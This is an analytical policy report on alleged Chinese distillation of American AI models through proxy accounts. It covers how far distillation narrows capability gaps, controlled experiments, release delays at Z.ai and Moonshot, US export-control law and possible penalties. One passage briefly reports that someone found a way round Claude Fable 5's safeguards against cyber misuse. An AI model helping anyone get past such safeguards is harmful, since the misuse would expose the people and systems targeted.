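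The factor of 20 somewhat overstates the difference, because R1's samples were longer. Epoch AI puts them at around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in all, which makes the illustrative collection eight times as large in tokens. But the assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange may be too low for long coding tasks. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That would be roughly 1% to 3% of V3's pretraining set, and at least seven times the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Under either assumption, the collection is large for fine-tuning but tiny compared with a pretraining set.

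A small share of the data can matter because fine-tuning builds on what the model learned in pretraining. A pretrained model can continue a text in many ways, including as a careless student would or as an expert would, and fine-tuning makes it favour the expert's way. This takes far fewer examples than pretraining because the model already has most of the knowledge it needs. The distiller can also prompt for thousands of worked examples of exactly the skill its model lacks, whereas web pages often give a finished program or a final answer without the false starts that led to it.

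More data does not reliably produce a better student, though. Interconnects reports many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. In his later essay, Lambert writes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that good prompts are often harder to obtain than good answers. He thought the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February were negligible. Anthropic's September figure was about 80 times higher, so his judgement no longer covers what DeepSeek allegedly did.

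### What controlled experiments have found

*DistillGuard* tested how much a student model gains from seeing its teacher's reasoning. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general requests. One student trained on full answers and another on the same answers without the reasoning steps. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the student trained with reasoning scored 67.8% and the other scored 31.4%. Removing the reasoning did no harm on programming problems, where the student trained with it scored 91.5%. The paper's explanation is that a program, unlike a bare number, already contains the reasoning behind it.

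The gap in mathematics may overstate how much the reasoning steps helped. The student could already solve many such problems before the experiment, and training on answers alone may have taught it to stop writing out its working. Some of the gap would then come from answer-only training making the student worse. Both models also come from the Qwen family, and the teacher ran with its thinking mode switched off, so the "reasoning" was the working shown in an ordinary answer. A commercial model's hidden reasoning trace could help a student more or less than this.

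There is less evidence on the effect of the number of queries, which *DistillGuard* kept fixed. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that researchers usually treat as one: how many queries the distiller can make and how many different prompts it has. The study used the same 5,231 school-level mathematics problems throughout and varied the number of queries, with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen distilled from R1 as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. A distiller with spare queries can ask the same question again when the first answer is wrong and keep the better answer.

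The teacher model in the experiment was set up to distort its outputs to hinder distillation, so the results do not give a general rate of improvement per query. However, the distinction between more problems and more answers per problem is useful for interpreting Anthropic's totals. Sixteen million exchanges could mean 16 million different problems, or one million problems with 16 answers each, which would make quite different training sets.

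### How much of the gap does it close?

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage, but that it probably narrows the gap several-fold.

Without distillation, matching the GPQA scores of the models distilled from R1 would have taken several times more pretraining compute, and matching their MATH scores would have taken orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI distrusts the MATH result because a developer can tune a distilled model to a particular benchmark. As a broader check, it uses Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving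 in tokens in this case. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from and perform only slightly worse on many tests, but they are noticeably weaker at recalling facts.

These comparisons measure different things (pretraining compute, tokens and model size), and none involves a Chinese company distilling Claude through proxy accounts. "Several-fold" is therefore a reasonable but uncertain estimate for matching a model that already exists.

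A US official gave distillation much more credit, telling Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, according to The Straits Times. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Epoch AI's assessment also casts doubt on whether the gap had narrowed much. In April it judged that the capability gap had not changed much over time, tentatively because the gap in computing power had not changed much either.

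Several researchers think people overstate distillation's importance. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when American officials accused Moonshot over Kimi K3 in July, experts replied that there was no evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Moonshot denies that the improvement came from distillation and attributes it to changes in the model's architecture. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect as a teacher for Kimi K3. He also argues that distillation's contribution is shrinking because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

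Anthropic's September count for Moonshot, which covers May to July, weakens the argument from lack of evidence. It doesn't settle the argument about Kimi K3, because Moonshot released that model in July and could have used only part of the material in it. Lambert's objection about reinforcement learning holds up better because it doesn't depend on the size of the campaigns. That objection doesn't imply that distillation is useless, and Lambert wrote in February that a collection the size of MiniMax's could meaningfully improve a model.

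### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

If distillation helps, making it harder should slow the companies that rely on it. Reuters reported in November 2026 that this had started to happen. Zhipu (Z.ai) had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so, according to two anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that new US restrictions on overseas computing could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

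Moonshot's main problem is computing power. It usually releases a major model about every six months, but people familiar with the matter said the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. Its next major model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). One source said that safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy.

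The computing rule took effect on 19 November, and some data centre operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue, according to Lin. The rule is therefore unlikely to explain much of why GLM-5.5 was already late in November. Safeguards are the only cause anyone has named for that delay, and the source said they were "partly" responsible. A model with roughly 3 trillion parameters could also be late for ordinary engineering reasons. The longer delays at both companies are forecasts of the computing rule's effects, and the forecast for Moonshot depends on a complete loss of access, which had not happened.

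Kyle Chan's distinction between post-training and pretraining implies that safeguards should delay intermediate releases before they delay flagships. The news from Z.ai fits this only loosely, because the company released an intermediate model, GLM-5.4, in the same week that Reuters reported the flagship's delay. But a flagship also needs post-training, so a shortage of good training answers could delay it too.

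This evidence comes from a few anonymous people. Z.ai and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, and someone close to a late project may prefer to blame American safeguards rather than the company's own engineers. If the reports are right, they support a moderate view of distillation, in which a developer that loses some access to Claude and GPT slows down and looks for another teacher model. Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, also predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most and large technology companies least. That fits Z.ai and Moonshot but doesn't explain why Alibaba, one of the largest companies, allegedly ran by far the biggest campaign.

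### Does distillation bypass chip controls?

Just Security argues that distillation undercuts the logic of chip controls "at the software layer". The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. On this view, a developer that can't buy enough chips can train on the outputs of models built with other companies' chips. Interconnects takes a much less alarmed view but also calls distillation a shortcut to more compute. Getting access to a banned API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors and setting them up. Chip controls may even encourage distillation, because a company that can't spend its money on chips can spend it on queries.

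Anthropic concludes the opposite from the same campaigns, arguing that if distilling at scale takes advanced chips, chip controls limit distillation too. The GPU hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and the millions of attempts R1-Zero made in training support the premise.

These two positions are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's effective computing power is E = k × C, where C is its stock of chips and k is the gain from distillation. If a rival's E is 1, a developer with a tenth of the rival's chips and no distillation has an E of 0.1. If distillation triples the value of each chip, E rises to 0.3 and the tenfold gap shrinks to a little more than threefold, which offsets much of the effect of the controls. But halving the developer's chips would still halve E, to 0.15, and losing one chip would now reduce E by as much as losing three did before, so in that sense distillation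 makes the controls more valuable.

In reality k isn't constant and should fall as the student approaches its teacher, because there is less left to copy. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled OpenAI's o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. But a student can surpass its teacher. Interconnects notes that a version of Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to Anthropic's distillation of Opus into Sonnet.

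The people who spoke to Reuters expect the interval between Moonshot's releases to double with the loss of its overseas data centres. This suggests that chips are hard to replace, since if answers from other models could fully replace them, Moonshot could make up for the loss by collecting more answers. The evidence is imperfect because answers from Claude and GPT were becoming harder to get at the same time. Lambert thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation, which he considers almost impossible to block completely.

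How much the controls gain from this depends on where the chips come from. Distilled data makes Huawei processors more productive as well as Nvidia ones, and Z.ai has already switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Lin that China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough capacity for training, and that 2027 will be critical in showing whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but says the move to domestic hardware could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to export controls. If he is right about both, the controls will limit what developers can do with distilled answers most over the next few years, and less after that.

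## Does export control law reach a model's answers?

The EAR cover a model's answers only in unusual cases. They clearly cover the chips that run an American model, and since November 2026 they also restrict renting those chips to Chinese companies.

The law on access to the model is less settled. BIS long treated remote use of software as a service that the EAR don't cover. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its models, then lifted the order after 18 days. The EAR therefore don't normally require a licence to sell access, but the legal argument behind the order remains unresolved.

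The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| What the customer gets | Does the supplier need a licence? | Provision | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, for about 45 countries, and anywhere if the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China | Control list entries 3A090 and 4A090 | Mostly how readily BIS should approve sales |
| Remote use of chips | Yes, for the chips, if the data centre provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power | Section 744.24 | Whether BIS has this power, and whether an older rule already banned the practice |
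| Model weights | Not in general, but BIS can require one for particular recipients or uses | Part 744; formerly entry 4E091 | Little, since weights probably count as technology |
| Remote use of a model | Not normally | Section 744.22(b), in the June order | Whether giving access "releases" the model |
| A model's answer | Only if it contains controlled, unpublished technology | The entry for the item that the answer helps to make or use | Which answers qualify, and who exports them |

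### What counts as technology, and as an export

Under the EAR, technology is roughly information necessary to develop, produce or use an item the regulations cover. Its form doesn't matter, so instructions for making a controlled machine part can be technology whether they appear in a drawing, an email or a conversation.

Exporting such an item normally means sending or taking it out of the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains a second kind of export, the deemed export, under section 734.13(b). If someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Under this rule, an engineer in California who shows controlled designs to a visiting colleague from India has exported them to India. Permanent residents of the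 United States don't count as foreign persons.

When Claude answers a prompt from a customer abroad, Anthropic might have exported the model, the answer, or both. The model stays in the data centre, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has released it. Anthropic does send the answer abroad, but a corrected Python script or a solved geometry problem isn't usually needed to make anything on the control list.

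BIS's own guidance supports the view that remote use isn't an export of the model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In these, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside the EAR if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions are still on the bureau's website. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

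Section 734.7 also excludes published information, meaning information available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. An answer that repeats a textbook probably qualifies. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that many answers don't, because the model produces each one for a single customer and can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published. Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion might apply to Fable itself, as widely disseminated software. That seems doubtful, since the public could use Fable but couldn't obtain a copy.

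### Renting chips abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required licences for advanced chips before November 2026. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the requirement covered about 40 countries, and companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips going to China and Macau.

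The law on renting chips was less clear. An October 2023 rule restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It didn't specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies then built data centres in Southeast Asia to sell computing to Chinese customers who couldn't buy the chips.

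Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that in May 2025 BIS told suppliers to watch for cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers, because the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. BIS added that a foreign company doing such training could end up on the Entity List.

The rule of 19 November 2026 added section 744.24, which is much more explicit. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a restricted company. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation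 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company, its only Chinese customer. The data centre is below the threshold. If the company later rents another 300, the operator needs authorisation for chips it already has, because the rule also covers later changes of use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid this requirement, and neither does spreading the chips across linked sites, because BIS counts their capacity together.

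A supplier also has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

The exemptions are narrow. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes one for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users. Their operators must report to BIS, and the exemption doesn't cover systems that use generative models.

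The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. This requirement doesn't apply to recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, though they must report monthly. Holland & Knight add that a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

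BIS's authority for the rental restrictions is open to challenge. WilmerHale point out that BIS had previously supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now claims that the October 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. This claim is hard to reconcile with its older guidance that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR, and could expose operators to penalties for business they reasonably thought was legal.

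### Why the data-centre rule doesn't cover most model access

The November rule requires a licence only for chips. If a model answers a Chinese company's prompts using chips in Virginia that have never left the United States, nobody has exported the chips, so section 744.24 doesn't apply.

It is less clear whether export controls apply when a provider runs its model on chips abroad. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the rule as covering data-centre customers that "train or provide models" for companies from restricted countries. This seems to include a firm that dedicates a cluster to one Chinese client. It is debatable whether it also includes a developer selling ordinary API access from a data centre in Singapore, because the client does not control the chips and shares them with other customers.

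Even if ordinary API sales count, few customers would reach the threshold. Anthropic's September figures for Alibaba average 1.6 million exchanges a day. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens, the chips would have to generate:

1.6 million × 2,000 / 86,400 seconds ≈ 37,000 tokens per second

That is about 49 tokens per second per chip if spread over 750 H100s. A chip serving many users at once can usually produce far more, so Alibaba's alleged traffic would probably have needed fewer than 750 chips. Long coding tasks could use ten times as many tokens, which would bring the total much closer to 750. But the threshold is still not much use against distillation, because even the largest alleged campaign might not reach it.

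### The control on model weights

The November rule also removed 4E091, the only entry on the control list that BIS had written for AI models. BIS had created it in January 2025 under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would have refused licences for many of them by default. The entry excluded published weights and closed models less powerful than the most powerful published ones. BIS thought that no model met the criteria yet.

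An accompanying foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights that foreign companies trained on chips subject to the EAR. In principle, the rule could have applied to a large Chinese model trained on Nvidia processors, whether or not the developer had used distillation. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, and those would have fallen under the exclusion.

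BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS therefore never applied the control during the 22 months it formally existed.

Without the old control on weights, BIS can still require an American developer to get a licence before sharing its weights if, for example, the recipient is on the Entity List or the weights might go to a foreign military-intelligence agency. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the actual technology. But the old control would have made little difference to distillation, since distillers don't need the weights.

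### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its most powerful models. The requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

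The order was about hacking, not Chinese developers' proxy accounts. The government believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse. Rozenshtein writes that Amazon reportedly demonstrated the technique, and that David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, described it as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), however, says the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

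Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip exports to particular Chinese customers, but had never issued one this broad.

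The letter cited two legal provisions:

- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

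Both provisions fit the order poorly. The military-intelligence provision concerns a short list of countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Japanese. That provision also applies only to items subject to the EAR, so Commerce still had to show that giving someone access to a model exports an item. The interim-controls provision raises a procedural question. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one.

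A Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Commerce might have defended the order by pointing to distillation. Commerce could argue that giving a customer access to a model is equivalent to releasing it if the customer can reproduce the model's abilities by asking enough questions. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a version of it called object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the EAR don't treat giving a foreigner object code inside the United States as a deemed export.

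The comparison works well for foreigners using Claude in the United States. It doesn't directly cover users abroad, because sending a copy of a program overseas is an ordinary export of software. But API customers don't receive a copy of the model in any form. The programmer in the comparison has the whole program to study, while a distiller has only a collection of answers and must train another model on them. Commerce could fairly reply that distillation is a much bigger commercial threat than reverse engineering. That would be a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't make access a release under current law.

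Commerce lifted the order in two stages. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. According to Mondaq, the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick found the safeguards appropriate after Commerce evaluated the risk of diversion. He also credited Anthropic with making "significant progress" and committing to work with the government on protocols and standards for the models' release.

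On 30 June Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on both models, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Lutnick cited both technical safeguards and promises of cooperation, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lifting the order a week later probably removed most of the practical reason for a court to decide the case.

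The episode showed that Commerce can get a model taken off the market within hours, at least if the company complies. An order like this would be a very blunt measure against distillation. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans even among customers who mostly had no reason to hide, and proxy accounts are designed to be harder to identify.

A letter requiring a licence only for service to Alibaba would be closer to BIS's normal practice and would not affect other customers. But Anthropic already refuses to serve Alibaba, which allegedly gained access through proxy accounts. The letter would mainly add a legal penalty for Anthropic if it failed to detect such accounts.

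### Proposals to extend the law

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS clearer authority. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* explains that it would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled items over a network, including through cloud computing. On 18 November, WilmerHale still described the bill as proposed. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

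Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this authority today, since the House would otherwise have had no need to pass it. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already claims.

If the bill passed, BIS would still have to write a rule before Claude required a licence. It would also have to identify the controlled item that customers were using remotely, which is harder now that 4E091 is gone. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, to publish technical thresholds for models of concern. Developers would then know in advance which models the government wanted to restrict. Anthropic had no such notice in June.

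In January 2024 Commerce proposed **identity checks for cloud customers**. American cloud infrastructure companies would have to verify their foreign customers' identities and report foreigners who trained large AI models. The proposal also included an exemption for some providers and special measures against certain foreign countries and persons, according to Steptoe's *AI and National Security Law* (2024). It is unclear whether Commerce still plans to adopt it. The proposal concerned companies that rent out computers, so it wouldn't obviously have applied to a developer selling answers through an API. The ownership checks in the November 2026 rule achieve part of the same aim, but only for data centres with advanced chips.

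### When an answer is controlled technology

An answer can require a licence even if access to the model doesn't. Just Security's article on outputs argues that this is already clear from the definition of technology, which depends on what the information is for, not on who or what produced it. If a model gave a user in Russia a working method for making a controlled radar component, the provider would have exported technology just as if one of its engineers had emailed the method.

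The article describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. The institute worked with a specialist in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's separate rules on defence equipment, and asked each model about several categories of equipment. Every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category, without any jailbreaking. The results make the radar example less far-fetched, but they are only indirect evidence about the EAR because the tests used the arms regulations. Nobody built the items to check whether the information was accurate.

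The article also concludes that the provider would normally be the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and with what safeguards. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so being tricked by a customer doesn't automatically excuse the provider. The same reasoning could apply when a customer lies about its identity. That would be an odd result in a distillation case, because the deceived American company would be the one that had broken export law.

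Most of what Chinese developers allegedly collected, such as general programming, mathematics and tool use, has no particular connection to a controlled item. The low-level code for AI chips that Anthropic claims Alibaba asked for is closer to controlled technology, because the EAR also control technology associated with advanced chips. But code that makes a chip run faster isn't obviously *necessary* for using the chip.

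Someone could argue instead that all the answers are technology for developing the student model. One problem is that the test under the EAR is what a particular piece of information is necessary for, while a distiller needs millions of answers and could do without any one of them. Another is that the student model is no longer on the control list. The argument would matter most if the customer were on the Entity List, because the licence requirement then usually extends to items that aren't on the control list. Even then, BIS would have to persuade a court that an ordinary coding answer is technology.

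A provider would also struggle to apply such a rule. Deciding whether a document contains controlled technology can take an expert hours, and the result may depend on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can falsify. The Just Security article therefore recommends focusing on the most sensitive fields. This makes sense for weapons and chip manufacturing, but it would leave most distillation unaffected.

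### A Singapore subsidiary buys access

Suppose the Pentagon has put a Chinese technology group on its 1260H list of Chinese military companies. The group's wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore opens an API account in its own name with an American provider. The subsidiary wants a million answers to coding questions, and the group will train a model on those answers. Neither company is on the Entity List, and the provider runs its model in the United States.

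The provider probably doesn't need a licence. It supplies remote use of a model, which BIS has traditionally treated as a service, and ordinary coding answers are unlikely to be controlled technology. The November rule's requirement for five countries, including Singapore, covers chips, so it doesn't apply here. The parent's 1260H listing doesn't create a licence requirement under the EAR either, but it should still prompt the provider to ask what the answers are for.

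The **Affiliates Rule** could matter if the parent were on the Entity List instead. BIS published this rule on 30 September 2025 to extend restrictions on listed parties to foreign companies they own. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule covers a company if parties on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or certain sanctions lists together own at least 50% of it. Two listed shareholders with 30% and 20% would be enough. The 1260H list doesn't count. Control alone doesn't count either, so a listed party that appoints the board but holds 40% of the shares wouldn't bring the company under the rule.

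BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 after a trade agreement with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but on that day BIS extended it through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The rule will take effect again after that unless BIS acts. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the United States agreed to the suspension in return for China suspending its restrictions on rare earth exports. That agreement may therefore determine whether an Entity List company's subsidiary in Singapore needs its own listing.

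Changing the facts of the case changes the result in different ways:

- **The subsidiary is itself on the Entity List**, as Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary has been since 23 November. The licence requirement then applies with or without the Affiliates Rule. It remains arguable whether model access or an ordinary answer is subject to the EAR at all, though a cautious provider would refuse the customer.
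- **The subsidiary rents 800 H100s in Singapore and runs its own model on them.** This exceeds the threshold in section 744.24, and the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China. The data centre needs authorisation even though neither company is on the Entity List.
- **The provider knows that the answers will help Chinese military intelligence.** The EAR's limits on US persons supporting such users can cover services, so the provider would probably need a licence even if it exported no technology.
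- **The subsidiary asks how to manufacture a controlled chip component.** If the answer contains unpublished technology that requires a licence for Singapore or for this customer, the provider needs one for that answer, however small the account.

In the original case, Anthropic's rules would bar the subsidiary. But another American provider could accept the subsidiary and let it distil, and the EAR would probably not stop the sale.

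## Which penalties are available, and have they been used?

US officials have threatened to punish Chinese developers for distillation, but as of early December 2026 they appear not to have penalised anyone for it. They could act without a new law. The Commerce Department can put a developer on the Entity List, the president can authorise blocking sanctions, a 2022 law punishes trade secret theft, and prosecutors or providers can bring fraud cases. Two bills in Congress would create a public list of distillers, and the Senate's version would also make penalties compulsory.

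### The existing instruments

| Instrument | Trigger | Standard of proof | Effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Acting against US security or foreign policy interests, or a significant risk of it | Reasonable cause to believe, on specific facts | Suppliers need a licence for items subject to the EAR | Doesn't clearly cover model access or rented computing |
| Entity List with Footnote 4 | Same | Same | Also covers more foreign-made goods that depend on US technology | Adds little for advanced AI chips, which another rule already covers |
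| Blocking sanctions | A foreign threat that the president declares a national emergency | An agency's own findings, which courts rarely overturn | Freezes US property and bars US persons from dealing with the party | Weaker against a company with few US ties |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 | Significant theft of US trade secrets that seriously threatens the country | A presidential finding that the party knowingly took part or benefited | At least five sanctions from a menu of twelve | A model's answers may not be trade secrets |
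| Criminal prosecution | Fraud or unauthorised computer access | Beyond reasonable doubt | Fines and prison | The accused are mostly in China |
| Civil lawsuit | Fraud or breach of contract | More likely than not | Damages and court orders | Judgments are hard to enforce in China |

The Entity List and blocking sanctions require the least public evidence. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that both rely on undisclosed records, often including classified intelligence. These records hold up well in court, but the public can check little of what they contain. In a criminal trial, defence lawyers could challenge the metadata that Anthropic says links accounts to particular laboratories. Officials could therefore list a company on evidence that would not be enough to convict one of its employees.

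The 2022 law covers parties that knowingly benefit from a theft as well as those that carry it out, so it could apply to a laboratory that buys transcripts from a reseller. But it is difficult to show that anyone stole a trade secret. Ordinary answers are hard to call secret because a provider sells them to any eligible customer. Hidden reasoning traces are more likely to qualify as trade secrets because the provider deliberately withholds them. According to Lin, OpenAI says it disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

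Fraud law fits the use of false accounts fairly well, but enforcing it is harder. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) thinks existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably not enough against coordinated campaigns with state links. An indictment could still make travel risky for an executive, and a lawsuit could work against a reseller with assets in the United States or a friendly country.

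### What they would cost a developer

The consultant Paul Triolo told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Both companies also publish the weights of many of their models. Suppose a similar developer in Beijing rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia, gives its weights away and sells API access around the world.

The November rule on overseas data centres already affects this developer, whose 5,000 chips are more than six times the threshold. The Malaysian operator therefore needs authorisation to keep serving it, whether or not anyone has accused the developer of distillation.

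**Entity List.** The developer would lose access to American chips, servers and software unless its suppliers got licences. It might legally keep some rented computing capacity below the threshold, because the data centre receives the chips and BIS long treated renting them out as a service outside the EAR. Many operators would probably drop a listed customer anyway. BIS has warned that it may list foreign companies involved in evading the new rule, according to Legal 500, and an operator that wants more Nvidia chips has little reason to take that risk.

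Listing would not stop the developer from publishing weights, and Americans could go on downloading its models.

A Footnote 4 designation would matter mostly if the developer replaced its rented H100s with weaker chips, which Tom's Hardware identifies as a possible gap for listed companies without the footnote.

**Blocking sanctions** would hurt the developer much more. American customers would have to stop paying for its API, and US banks would have to block its dollar payments, including any rent paid in dollars to the Malaysian operator. Just Security also expects blocking to raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

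It is less clear whether an American website could continue to host the weights. IEEPA, the statute behind blocking sanctions, bars the president from regulating trade in "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they halted restrictions on TikTok. Weights might or might not qualify as informational materials. Even if sanctions could stop the hosting, they would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

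Under the 2022 law, the effect would depend on which five sanctions the president chose. The options include full blocking, but also exclusion from US government contracts and from Export-Import Bank support, which would have little effect on a Beijing laboratory.

**Going to court.** A developer without American assets or staff could probably ignore a civil judgment.

The November rule may therefore hurt Moonshot more than an Entity List designation would, judging by the delays that people familiar with the company expect if it loses overseas computing. Penalties become less useful as a bargaining tool once the United States has restricted a company's computing for other reasons, because it has less left to threaten the company with and stopping distillation wouldn't bring the computing back.

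### The April memorandum

The White House memo of 23 April, NSTM-4, made foreign distillation an official concern of the administration, but it didn't penalise anyone. According to Just Security, Kratsios committed the administration to:

- share information with American AI companies about foreign campaigns, including the methods and actors involved
- help companies coordinate their defences with one another
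- develop best practices with industry for detecting and countering distillation
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

Only the last commitment concerns penalties, and it allows almost any response, including none. Some doubted that action would follow, citing a long history of disappointing US responses to Chinese intellectual property theft. Just Security agrees that this history is a fair warning but says the memo and the House bill together laid the groundwork for penalties.

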